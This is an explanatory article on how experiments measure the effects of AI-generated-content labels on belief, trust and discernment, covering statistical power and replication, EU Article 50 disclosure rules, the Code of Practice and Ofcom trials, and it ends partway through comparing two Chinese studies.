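# How replicable are the experiments behind AI labelling and disclosure rules?

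## How an experiment on AI disclosure works

AI disclosure is any notice that someone used AI to make a piece of content, or that a person is dealing with an AI system. For example, a newspaper may print a line above an article, a company may tell customers when a chat opens that they are talking to an AI, or a platform may put an icon on a video. An AI label is a notice visible on the content itself, such as an icon or the words "AI-generated". The European Union, China and California now require such notices, and researchers have run a growing number of experiments on how the notices affect people who see them. How far we can rely on those experiments depends first on how researchers design them.

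In the simplest experiment, two groups of people read the same news article, but one group's copy carries a line attributing it to an AI. Everyone then rates how accurate the article seemed, and the difference between the two groups' average ratings is the label effect.

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) ran almost exactly this experiment in Britain in mid-2024. Their 3,861 participants read an article laid out like a BBC News page about universal basic income, a proposal to pay everyone a regular sum whether or not they work. About half saw a version that ended with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" and a round AI icon. This group's confidence in the article's accuracy averaged 0.163 points lower than the rest's on a five-point scale.

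The experiment used random assignment, meaning that chance decided which copy each participant saw, so the gap can be attributed to the label. People who normally choose to read labelled articles may already differ from people who avoid them in age, politics or fondness for technology. Random assignment spreads those differences across both groups, apart from chance imbalances that shrink as the groups grow. Both copies had the same text and differed only in the label, so the 0.163-point gap does not show whether AI writes worse articles than people do. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) also points out this limit of such designs.

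### One version each, or both

Wang and colleagues used a between-subject design, in which each person sees one version. In a within-subject design, each person sees both labelled and unlabelled items. A generous rater scores both kinds higher, so the generosity cancels out in the comparison and researchers need fewer people.

*News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less* (Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments with both designs. In the first, 3,029 Americans rated the accuracy of COVID-19 headlines on a four-point scale, and each person saw only headlines tagged as written by an AI reporter or only headlines tagged as written by a human reporter. The AI tag lowered ratings by 0.076 points. In the second, which used a within-subject design, 1,005 people saw both tags, and the AI tag lowered ratings by 0.145 points. The standard error, which is the typical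 size of the chance error in an estimate, was 0.015 in both experiments, so the within-subject design gave the same precision with about a third of the people.

It also produced an effect nearly twice as large. The samples and headlines differed too, so the design may not explain all of that, but it could explain some. A label stands out more when only some items carry it, and participants who see both kinds of item can guess what the researchers are testing. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* describes an earlier experiment with Airbnb host profiles in which the AI attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Which design is better depends on the setting being studied, since a social media feed mixes labelled and unlabelled posts, while someone who opens a single article sees only that article.

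Longoni and colleagues compared an AI tag with a human tag, whereas Wang and colleagues compared a label with no label. Only the second comparison strictly measures the effect of a label. In practice, the two may give similar results. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, used unlabelled headlines as their baseline and found drops of similar size, probably because readers assume that a person wrote a headline unless something indicates otherwise.

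### What researchers measure

Perceived accuracy is the most common outcome. Altay and Gilardi asked "How accurate is the claim in the above headline?" and offered six answers from certainly false to certainly true. Credibility often differs from perceived accuracy. *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (2024) bases its credibility score on ratings of how biased, fair and objective an article seems, and scores expertise and readability separately. Trust in the author is a third outcome. Longoni and colleagues asked at the end of the survey how far participants trusted an AI reporter (or a human reporter) to write accurate headlines, so the question was more about a kind of author than about what participants had just read.

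Other outcomes concern what people would do. Sharing intention is how likely people say they are to pass a post on. Persuasion is a change in their opinion on the issue itself. Observed behaviour, which is much rarer, is what participants actually do while the researchers watch. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people in a laboratory tokens they could spend to reveal the source behind a news article, and later asked whether they would subscribe to the outlet.

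A disclosure can change some of these outcomes without changing others. Wang and colleagues found that their label lowered confidence in the article's accuracy and slightly lowered interest in learning more about basic income, but did not change support for the policy. Prajod and colleagues found in the laboratory that a one-line disclosure increased source-checking without lowering trust scores or subscriptions, while a detailed disclosure increased source-checking and lowered both. The meaning of the source-checking is also debatable. The researchers chose it as a sign of lower trust, but participants said in interviews that they mostly checked sources because the topic interested them.

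The gap between believing and sharing is especially wide. With no labels present, Altay and Gilardi's participants rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones on the six-point scale, but were very slightly more willing to share the false ones. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* similarly reports that people who could tell true from false when asked about accuracy made much less use of that ability when asked about sharing. A finding that labels reduce "trust" or "engagement" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which question the participants answered.

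### Why discernment matters

A fall in belief is desirable only if the content is false. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI-generated images, some with one of several labels and some without. Every label reduced belief in the posts' claims. But fact-checkers or journalists had already flagged all the images as misleading, so any reduction would look like a success. The experiment didn't include AI illustrations that weren't misleading, and the same label might have reduced belief in those just as much.

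Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, argue that researchers should therefore show people both true and false content and take discernment as the main outcome:

discernment = average rating of true content − average rating of false content

Longoni and colleagues' first experiment shows why it matters to test both true and false headlines. The AI tag lowered ratings of true headlines by 0.068 points and of false headlines by 0.085. The tag would have looked beneficial in a study of false headlines alone and harmful in a study of true ones alone. Discernment, the gap between ratings of true and false headlines, rose by 0.017 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from no change.

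Guay and colleagues caution that the formula treats believing one more true item as equal in value to disbelieving one more false item. True news is far more common than false news, so a small drop in belief in true items could outweigh a larger drop in belief in false ones. They want researchers to state how they will weight the two before collecting data.

The most complete design varies both whether a claim is true and whether a human or AI made the content. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) had 1,354 people judge 24 posts that paired true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But labels also made participants less willing to believe true claims with labelled AI images, and more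 willing to believe false claims with human-made images. The second change is called an implied authenticity effect, in which people believe unlabelled content more because other content is labelled. Altay and Gilardi tested for this effect in headlines and did not find it.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured discernment with d′, a statistic from signal detection theory that separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no". To calculate it, they converted the shares of true and false claims that each person accepted to positions on the standard bell curve, then subtracted the position for false claims from the position for true ones. The average d′ was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Someone who accepts about 59% of true claims and 41% of false ones scores close to 0.47, while someone who accepts 58% and 42% scores close to 0.41. The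 labels seem to have made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the result only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.046).

### How large an effect is, and who could have found it

Raw points are hard to compare across scales. Longoni and colleagues report their 0.076 points as 7.6 percentage points, while Altay and Gilardi convert the same result to 1.9. Wang and colleagues divide their own result by the distance between the two ends of the scale, a method that would turn the 0.076 points into 2.5. Cohen's d, the usual standardised effect size, avoids some of this confusion. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. If the unlabelled group averages 3.2, the labelled group 3.0 and the standard deviation is 1.0, then d is 0.2. With bell-shaped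 answers, a random member of the unlabelled group would then give a higher rating than a random member of the labelled group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the two groups' answers did not differ.

In Longoni and colleagues' first experiment, the accuracy effect was 0.076 ÷ 1.04, or about 0.07. Average trust in the reporter was 3.30 for humans and 2.57 for AI, with standard deviations near 0.94, so d was about 0.78. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first uses the spread of single ratings and the second uses the spread between people. Calculated the second way, the accuracy effect would probably be nearer 0.2, which is still several times smaller than the trust effect among the same people in the same survey. For comparison, *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles and found an ordinary difference of d = 1.12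 between people's ratings of true and false news.

Detecting small effects requires large samples. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Statistical power is the probability that a study will get a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. To reach the usual 80% power with two equal groups, a study needs roughly 16 ÷ d² people per group, where d is the effect size. That means 64 per group for an effect of 0.5, 400 for 0.2 and 1,600 for 0.1. Studies with far fewer people miss most real effects of these sizes, and the significant results they do produce tend to overstate the size of the effect.

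Statistical power also determines how much a null result can rule out. Wang and colleagues estimated an effect on policy support of −0.022 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.045, so their data are hard to reconcile with a drop of much more than a tenth of a point. A null result from 40 people would usually be consistent with both a large effect and no effect.

### Plans and repetitions

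An experiment with four outcomes, three labels and several subgroups offers dozens of possible comparisons, and a few will look significant by luck. Preregistration makes it harder to pick those out afterwards, because researchers publish a dated record of their hypotheses, planned sample and analysis before they see data. Wang and colleagues registered a prediction that telling people about generative AI beforehand would strengthen the label effect. It weakened the effect instead, and anyone can see from the record that the prediction failed.

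Registering a plan only helps if somebody checks the published paper against it. *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, a replication of *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation*, notes that the original team had registered a question about whether a prompt to think about accuracy would make people share less false news. The published effect came from true headlines instead, and the article did not mention the registered hypothesis. Registered reports are stricter: reviewers assess the plan and a journal accepts the paper before data collection begins, so a disappointing result can't prevent publication.

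Replication means collecting new data. In a direct replication, researchers repeat the original procedure as closely as they can, though FORRT's *Execution of Replications*, a guide from a network that promotes open research, allows for translation and for replacing outdated materials. In a conceptual replication, they test the same claim with different materials, measures or people. Altay and Gilardi's second study is close to a direct replication. They repeated their main test with fewer headlines, slightly different label wording and British participants alongside Americans, and found a drop of 0.11 points, compared with 0.17 in the first study. The same team ran both studies, and replication by an independent team is a harder test. Wang and colleagues' experiment works as a conceptual replication of the headline studies, with a full article and a different label. *Investigating the replicability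 of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of 274 published claims, or 55.1%, were replicated with significant results in new data.

The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) distinguishes replicability from reproducibility and robustness. Reproducibility means that the same analysis of the same data gives the same numbers. Robustness means that other reasonable analyses of those data lead to the same conclusion, as when Wang and colleagues dropped their survey weights and the effect moved from −0.163 to −0.197. Because both checks use the original data, neither can reveal that the original sample was a fluke.

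### Who takes part

Most participants in this field come from opt-in panels, pools of people who volunteered to take online surveys. Nobody knows how likely a given citizen is to be in one. Longoni and colleagues describe their samples as representative because the panel company matched them to the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and region, but matching on four traits doesn't make volunteers typical in other ways. The matching can also be looser. Of the 682 EU residents in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, 70% were under 35 and nine were 65 or older.

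In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Wang and colleagues used one from a panel whose operator recruits members by drawing addresses from the British postal file. Random assignment gives a fair estimate of the effect within a sample, whether it is a probability sample or made up of volunteers. Using volunteers is a problem only if they react to labels differently from everyone else. Longoni and colleagues looked for traits that predicted a stronger reaction and found none, which is mildly reassuring, although their estimates for particular kinds of people were imprecise.

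### Four separate questions

An experiment can be judged on whether its result is real, how large the effect is, whether it holds for other people and places, and whether it answers a question that a regulator has. A study can do well on one of these and badly on another. Wang and colleagues' accuracy result looks real, since they registered the hypothesis, the sample was large, and chance would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand tries. The effect is modest, about 4% of the scale's range. It is much less clear whether the result would hold elsewhere, because it rests on one article and one label in one country, at a time when about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure.

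What a regulator needs to learn from an experiment depends on the label's purpose. Wittenberg and colleagues distinguish labels meant to inform people about how content was made from labels meant to reduce the harm of misleading content. Belief in false content and discernment are the right outcomes for a harm-reducing label. If the aim is to inform, experiments should measure whether people notice and understand the label, and lower accuracy ratings for a truthful article are a side effect. Altay and Gilardi's participants took "AI-generated" to mean that AI had written the whole article, and the label's effect almost disappeared when the researchers explained that AI had only polished the text. People also may not notice a label. In Longoni and colleagues' first experiment, each participant read at least 30 headlines, all with the same tag, yet 18% could not correctly recall whether the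 reporter had been a human or an AI.

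## What disclosure rules require and the evidence regulators have used

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets separate disclosure duties for providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, and deployers, the organisations and professionals that use those systems, such as newspapers and advertising agencies. People who use AI for purely private purposes are not deployers under the Act, so Article 50 does not require them to label what they make.

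### What Article 50 requires

Companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can recognise it as artificial. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) is a voluntary guide to the marking and labelling duties, written by six independent experts whom the European Commission's AI Office appointed. For most images, audio and video, it calls for both digitally signed metadata attached to the file and a watermark in the content that people can't perceive.

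Whether those marks survive is an engineering question. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of what social media platforms label, warns that the marks are easy to remove. Experiments on readers and viewers are more relevant to visible notices, which are the deployers' responsibility.

Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. They must also disclose AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional need only a notice that doesn't spoil the work, and some law enforcement uses are exempt.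 In every other case the notice must be clear and reach people no later than their first exposure to the content.

Wang and colleagues put their label on an article laid out like a BBC News page. Under the exception for edited text, a broadcaster in the EU would not have to label such an article if its editors had reviewed it and taken responsibility for it. The experiment is therefore a better guide to the effects of voluntary labels on news than of compulsory ones. Altay and Gilardi found that people take "AI-generated" to mean that AI wrote the whole article. That assumption would often be wrong for a voluntary label on edited text, but less wrong for a compulsory label, because the law requires one only where nobody has reviewed the text or nobody takes responsibility for it.

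These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, with one delay. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the EU published an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, on 24 July. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August got until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The extension covered only machine-readable marking, according to *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker. Deployers still had to label deepfakes and unreviewed text from 2 August, and providers of new systems had to mark their output from the same date. The extension has now expired (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A provider that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

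Other governments' rules differ in scope. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden marks, and a separate rule on short videos followed in May 2026. A much narrower New York law, in effect since June 2026, applies to advertisements that feature AI-generated performers.

### The argument from a right to know

When the European Commission released the Code in June 2026, it said in its press release that "Europeans have a right to know" whether AI has made or altered what they see, hear or read (European Commission, 2026). If they do have that right, a regulator doesn't need to show that labels change anybody's beliefs, just as patients can be entitled to see their medical records even if reading them changes no decision. On this view, finding that a label had no effect on belief would not count against the law, and finding that it lowered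 belief would only describe a side effect.

The Code's reasoning is similar. Its recitals, which give the reasons for the commitments that follow, describe disclosure as a way to make people aware of content's artificial origin, not to inform them about its trustworthiness. The recitals on labelling mention deception, manipulation and damage to public trust as dangers, but cite no study of how people respond to labels. The recitals on machine-readable marking do refer to "scientific reports", to support the point that no single marking technique is enough in most cases.

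The right to know is a good argument for some duty to disclose, but it can't settle what the label should look like, where it should go or what it should cover, because the right is of little use to people who never notice the label or who misread it. The Code's rules on these matters rely on many predictions about how people will respond. Signatories must place the label so that people recognise it immediately, without "sustained attention", and keep it visible long enough to be noticed under normal conditions. Someone has to find out which labels meet that standard. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), a legal analysis of the EU rules, similarly concludes that it matters who triggers a label and how people interpret it, as well as whether there is one.

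Scope is the harder problem because plenty of AI content will circulate without a label. Private individuals have no duty to label, marks get lost, and some deployers will ignore the law. If people take a missing label as a sign that a human made the content, labelling only some AI content will leave them better informed about that content but worse informed about everything else. The evidence on this implied authenticity effect is mixed. Even someone who cares only about knowledge, not persuasion or trust, therefore needs experiments to find out whether a given scheme leaves people better informed overall.

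The Commission justifies the rules by their expected effects as well as by the right. The same press statement adds that "transparency is how we protect trust". The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) justifies the rules on the grounds that they help people recognise AI content and so reduce the risk of deception and manipulation. These claims could turn out to be false. The claim about trust is particularly hard to test, because a label that lowers trust in one post might still protect trust in the media over several years, if people come to believe that someone would have warned them about a fake. A ten-minute experiment can measure the initial drop in trust but can't show whether labels protect trust over years.

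### What the drafters consulted

The people who wrote the Code had some contact with this research. The chairs wrote in the first draft, the European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), that the evolving literature on transparency of AI content had informed them. CWI, a Dutch research institute, reports that its researcher Abdallah El Ali was one of more than 180 participants in the discussions on labelling. El Ali co-wrote the laboratory study by Prajod and colleagues.

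The European Commission paid for three studies to inform the Code, one each on text, audio, and images and video. The studies, presented in *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (2026), deal mainly with the technology of marking and detection. For evidence on how people respond to labels, the drafters had a user test of the EU's icons and submissions from participants.

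One of the fuller submissions came from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. In *Written input for the AI Office Working Group 2*, Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2025) began by asking whether labels were meant to flag synthetic content, warn people or empower them. They argued that each goal calls for different information. A short standard label might be enough for flagging, if people see it. To decide how far to trust an article, people need to know more, such as exactly what the AI did and who checked it. If the aim is to protect trust in the whole information environment, which they took to be the goal of recital 133 of the AI Act, people also need ways to act, such as filtering out AI-written news or complaining about it.

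The four-page submission links to experiments, group interviews and policy articles side by side, mostly without sample sizes or effect sizes, so a drafter who read only the submission could not have told a strong finding from a weak one. One of its more practical claims, about how long a disclosure should be, came from an experiment that was still unpublished. In that experiment, a two-sentence disclosure produced the most trust, and a five-sentence one produced less. The experiment closely resembles the laboratory study by Prajod and colleagues, including Cools, which had 40 participants. If it is the same study, there was very little evidence on length.

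When AlgoSoc's researchers commented again, on the first draft, Miotto and Helberger praised its taxonomy of generative AI uses because people who see only "AI-generated" may assume that AI did everything. The second draft dropped the taxonomy, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026). The final Code restored a simpler version, which offers one icon for fully generated content and another for content that AI has modified.

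Supporters of labelling rules make at least three empirical claims: that the public wants labels, that people understand them, and that labels improve people's judgement. Each claim needs its own kind of study, because evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### Does the public want labels?

Surveys can measure public support for AI labels, ideally with a probability sample and questions about particular labels and their drawbacks. The best-known figures come from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Its *How can tech firms help users spot deepfakes?* (2025) reports that 85% of adults support platforms attaching AI labels to content and 34% have seen one.

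Support of 85% is high enough that a majority probably favoured labels even if the sample was somewhat unrepresentative. But respondents gave up nothing by supporting labels in general, and the figure doesn't show how many would still want them on every AI-retouched holiday photo, or on accurate articles that readers would then believe less. The 34% is also hard to interpret, because people who scrolled past a label without noticing it would say they had never seen one. The figure therefore reflects both how rare labels were and how easy they were to miss.

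Ofcom published these figures alongside *Deepfake Defences 2* (2025), a discussion paper on what it calls attribution measures: watermarks, metadata about a file's origin, AI labels, and notes that add context. The paper draws on a literature review, interviews with experts and users, a user survey, and Ofcom's own technical tests of watermarking tools. The tests showed that basic edits can often strip a watermark. Ofcom concluded that attribution measures can help people engage with content more critically "when deployed with care and proper testing", and that the pace of change makes sweeping claims unwise. Ofcom's new evidence was about opinions and watermarks, so the paper had to rely on other people's research for the effects of labels on judgement.

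Helberger and colleagues cite group interviews in which Dutch news audiences asked what data the AI relied on and wanted to distinguish fully generated content from partly assisted work. They also cite research in which news readers wanted to know whether AI had written an article even if an editor had checked it, so they argue that the Act's exception for edited text doesn't match what citizens need. Group interviews can reveal what people want from labels, but they are a poor way to measure how many people want it. If the finding holds up in larger samples, the EU will have based its law on a right to know while exempting much of the news that people say they want to know about.

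### Do people notice and understand labels?

Testing this requires randomly assigning participants to see different label designs. They should come across the label while doing something else, such as scrolling through a feed, and only afterwards answer questions about whether they saw it and what they thought it meant. Some of those questions have right answers, such as whether AI made the whole image or changed part of it, and whether the label means that the post is false.

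The EU icon test is the closest a regulator has come to running its own labelling experiment. Bontcheva and colleagues describe it in an annex to the Code. The tests, held in several member states, covered perceived authenticity, noticeability and recognition, understandability, and trust. All the designs scored high on noticeability, but those with a clear text label, such as "modified", did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. Participants said explicit text made the type of content less ambiguous.

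This result is plausible and fits the worry that a bare "AI" leads people to guess. But the annex doesn't name the countries or give the sample size, the number of designs or the size of the improvement. According to the annex, the methods and findings will be published, and outsiders need them to judge how far to trust the result. Publication would not be unusual, since the Commission's website already has a *Behavioural research study to create an EU harmonised label* for a label on product durability guarantees.

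Two official accounts of the icon test also differ. The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content*, the download page for the icons, says that performance improved "across all measures" when a text label accompanied the basic icon. The annex reports significant gains only on noticeability and clarity. The difference matters because the test also measured trust and perceived authenticity, and it isn't obvious what would count as an improvement on those. If the label is not meant to tell people whether content is trustworthy, a design that raises trust in the content arguably has an effect it shouldn't.

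The Code only partly follows the icon test's findings. Signatories must use a label whose main element is the letters "AI", but they are only encouraged to add whether AI generated or modified the content. The icon set still includes the basic version without any words, so a deployer can comply with the less clear design. The letters must be in English unless national language law rules that out, although the usual abbreviation is "IA" in French, Spanish and Italian and "KI" in German. Many people in those countries will recognise "AI" anyway, but how many, and whether older people do, would need to be measured. The answer could differ between member states, which is one reason to want to know which countries the icon test covered.

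An icon that most people notice in a user test may go unnoticed in ordinary life, where nobody has asked them to look at icons. Helberger and colleagues warned the drafters that people tend to overlook labels. Miotto and Helberger repeated the point in a second submission, citing two studies of related problems. Dobber and colleagues tested traffic-light ratings of truthfulness on political advertisements, and Sharevski and Zeidieh studied misinformation warnings among people who are blind or have low vision. Both studies are relevant, the second especially to the Code's requirement that labels be accessible, but neither measures how often sighted people miss an AI icon on a video. Miotto and Helberger sensibly concluded that the EU should test its icons with users before anyone deployed them.

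### Do labels improve judgement?

Testing this claim requires the most demanding kind of study, an experiment that measures discernment with and without labels. Researchers would then need to check a good laboratory result on a real platform, over months instead of minutes.

Ofcom ran a trial with several of these features in March 2025, described in *Helping Users to Assess Content Online* (2026). It recruited 6,000 UK adults through Prolific, an opt-in panel, and matched them to the UK population. Everyone saw the same 15 posts in a mock social media feed, ten true and five false. After each post, participants said whether it was true or false and how confident they were. Confident correct answers received a high accuracy score, and confident wrong answers received a low one. Participants were paid £1.20 for taking part, plus £0.06 for each correct answer.

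The trial combined three kinds of training with four kinds of labelling, making twelve groups. Before the feed began, some participants took a short quiz on how to spot false content. Others took the quiz and also saw a reminder of its lessons halfway through the feed, and the rest had no training. The false posts carried a notice that independent fact-checkers had flagged the information as fake, a notice that AI had flagged it as fake, a note from other users explaining what was wrong, or no label. The trial was adaptive, meaning that an algorithm used the incoming results to assign more of the later participants to the groups that were doing best. This finds the best combination with fewer people, but gives less precise estimates for combinations that do badly early on.

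The quiz, the reminder and the fact-checker notice together had the largest effect, raising the accuracy score on false posts by 18.55% compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 16.49% to 20.61%). Other combinations of training and labels had similar effects. On their own, the quiz and reminder did substantially better than labels, even though the labels marked the false posts directly and the quiz did not. User notes alone had no statistically significant effect, though that group may have been small if the algorithm assigned few people to it. None of the other eleven groups differed significantly from the control group on true posts, so the better scores on false posts did not come with greater suspicion of true ones.

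This is not evidence for AI labels, because no group saw a notice that AI had made the content. The notice that Ofcom's paper called an "AI label" told people that an AI system had judged the post to be fake. Ofcom's labels also appeared only on false posts, so anyone who believed them would have got those posts right. An Article 50 label goes on both accurate and misleading content, so a person who treated it as a sign of falsehood would make mistakes. The reassuring result on true posts doesn't apply to Article 50 labels either, because no true post in the trial had a label.

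The trial gives some reason to expect that an AI label will do little to aid judgement. If a "fake" notice helps less than a short quiz, one that reads only "AI" probably won't help more. Helberger and colleagues reported something similar for deepfakes. Tips on detecting synthetic content improved people's ability to spot it and did not seem to make them more sceptical of news media. They also cited research suggesting that labels on deepfakes make people more conscious of deepfakes in general and less willing to share good-quality information. Political satire may be an exception, since they cited work in which a label on AI-generated parodies helped viewers understand the joke and enjoy it more.

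Ofcom lists limits that would apply to almost any trial of this kind. Its feed was simulated, the effects might fade, and the results depend heavily on which 15 posts it chose. It adds that AI-generated false posts could give different results.

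## Small experiments and inflated effects

### Why small studies overstate effects

Suppose an AI label lowers belief in an article by 0.2 standard deviations (d = 0.2), and a research team shows the labelled version to 50 people and the unlabelled version to another 50. The standard error of the difference between the groups is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2 standard deviations, so chance error is typically as large as the effect the team is looking for.

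A result is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means an estimate beyond about 0.39. The true effect is half that, so the team gets a significant result only when chance pushes the estimate up by nearly one standard error. The probability of this, which is the study's power, is about 17%.

If 1,000 teams ran this study, about 170 would get a significant result. Their estimates would average about 0.5, or 2.5 times the true effect, and one or two would be in the wrong direction, with the label seeming to increase belief. The average across all 1,000 teams would still be 0.2. The bias comes from looking only at the significant results, so it can occur even if no team did anything wrong. Gelman and Carlin (2014) call the factor of 2.5 the exaggeration ratio, and recommend that researchers estimate it and the chance of a result in the wrong direction.

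The rough rule of 16 ÷ d² people per group for 80% power is a rounded version of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d², which comes to about 393 when d is 0.2. With groups of that size, even the significant results are close to the truth:

| People per group | Power | Smallest significant estimate | Average significant estimate | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 9% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 4.0 times |
| 50 | 17% | 0.39 | 0.50 | 2.5 times |
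| 100 | 29% | 0.28 | 0.37 | 1.8 times |
| 393 | 80% | 0.14 | 0.22 | 1.1 times |

All of this depends on a guess about the true effect. Fifty people per group would be plenty if the effect were 0.8. Error Statistics' *Do “underpowered” tests “exaggerate” population effects?* (2022) objects that an estimate exaggerates only relative to an effect already known on good evidence, and that this is a separate matter from power. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, points out that Gelman himself now says he would not use the method in practice and sees its value as mainly rhetorical.

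Larger studies of AI labels provide a basis for guessing the true effect size. The AI tag that Longoni and colleagues tested had an effect of roughly 0.2 or less on perceived accuracy, but nearly 0.8 on trust in the reporter. Small studies are therefore likely to greatly exaggerate how much labels affect belief in the content, but should exaggerate the effect on trust in an AI author much less.

### Why interactions need far more people

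A label improves discernment if it lowers belief in false posts more than in true ones. Testing this means estimating an interaction, which is a difference between two effects.

Interactions are hard to measure because their standard error is twice that of the overall label effect. Researchers estimate each of the two label effects from only half the participants, and subtracting one from the other combines their errors. Interactions are also usually smaller than overall effects. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) assumes the interaction is half as large, so its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the overall effect's. Matching the overall effect's ratio takes 16 times as many participants, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

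If a label lowers belief in false posts by 0.25 standard deviations and in true posts by 0.15, its average effect is 0.2. A study with 786 people in two groups can detect that average with 80% power. Detecting the 0.1 difference between the two effects with the same power takes about 12,600 people.

Other sources give different multiples because they measure the interaction differently or assume a different size. Baranger (2019) says in *Interaction analyses* that an interaction half the size of the main effect needs four times the sample. But he expresses both as correlations, and on that scale the difference in my example would be a quarter of the main effect, which also requires 16 times the sample. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, a follow-up to a study with 100 people in two groups needs 800 people to show that some condition weakens the original effect by 70%.

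Reversals are much easier to detect. If a label lowers belief in true posts by 0.2 standard deviations and raises belief in false ones by 0.2, the two effects differ by 0.4, and about 786 people are enough to detect that. But in a study with only 200 people in four groups, the estimated label effects must differ by about 0.55 standard deviations for the interaction to be significant. Small studies that find interactions will therefore tend to report large ones, whatever the true size.

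### The true-false crossover study

*Visible sources and invisible risks* (Lin and Zhang, 2026), published in the *Journal of Science Communication*, reports a striking reversal. Between March and May 2024, Lin and Zhang recruited 536 people through Credamo, a Chinese online panel, and kept 433 after removing those who failed an attention check or answered too quickly. Each person rated the credibility of eight science posts on a five-point scale. Four posts were true and four false, and each set was split evenly between food safety and disease prevention. GPT-4 wrote them all in the style of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, using material from an official site that debunks rumours. The survey software decided at random whether each post carried a red notice at the top, beginning "Attention", that a detector had identified the content as AI-generated.

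The label lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.30) and raised that of false posts by 0.71. The researchers had predicted the opposite in both cases. Without the label, participants rated true posts 0.84 points above false ones. With it, they rated false posts 0.09 points above true ones, a gap that was not statistically significant. Taken at face value, the label eliminated participants' ability to tell true posts from false ones. Lin and Zhang warn of a "heuristic trust trap", in which people take the label as a sign of objectivity, and suggest testing a second notice that the content is unverified.

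A small sample can't explain this result, because the two label effects differ by 0.92 points with a standard error of 0.063, which is more than 14 standard errors from zero. The study could measure the difference with this precision because each person rated both true and false posts.

The small number of posts is a bigger weakness. The label raised the credibility of the false food posts by about 1.05 points. The average rise across both topics was 0.71, so the rise for the false disease posts must have been about 0.4. Each topic's figure comes from only two posts, so the study provides good evidence about those four posts but much less about false science posts in general. Lin and Zhang found that credibility did not vary significantly between posts, but they acknowledge that this check had little statistical power with only eight posts. As they describe it, the check also did not test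 whether the label's effect varied between posts.

The article doesn't mention preregistration, explain its sample size or say where to find the data, so outsiders can't rule out mundane explanations, such as a mistake in recording which posts carried the label. Some of the follow-up analyses also needed more participants than the main one. One found an interaction within an interaction, in which participants with more negative attitudes to AI showed a smaller rise in belief in false posts about food, but not about disease.

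If the reversal is as large as reported, a replication with the same design would need only about 16 people for 80% power. But a replication that small would miss a smaller, more plausible effect. Detecting a reversal a tenth as large would take about 1,600 people.

They would also need many more posts. If the label's effect varies between false posts with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, using four posts leaves a standard error of 0.2, however many people rate them. With 40 posts, it would fall to about 0.06. An independent team should register the interaction as its main test, reuse the original eight posts and red label, and add several dozen new posts chosen by a rule fixed in advance.

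### A similar study on the same panel

Li and Yang (2024) ran a similar experiment on Credamo in April 2024, while Lin and Zhang were collecting their data. They recruited 957 people, analysed the responses of 800, and published the results in *JMIR Formative Research* as *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*. Participants rated true and false health-related news and advertisements on seven-point scales. Half saw a yellow warning sign and the words "Content generated by AI" on every item, and the other half saw no labels.

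The label had no significant effect on perceived accuracy or credibility, and neither effect depended significantly on whether the content was true. Expressing the changes as percentages of each scale's range makes the two studies comparable:

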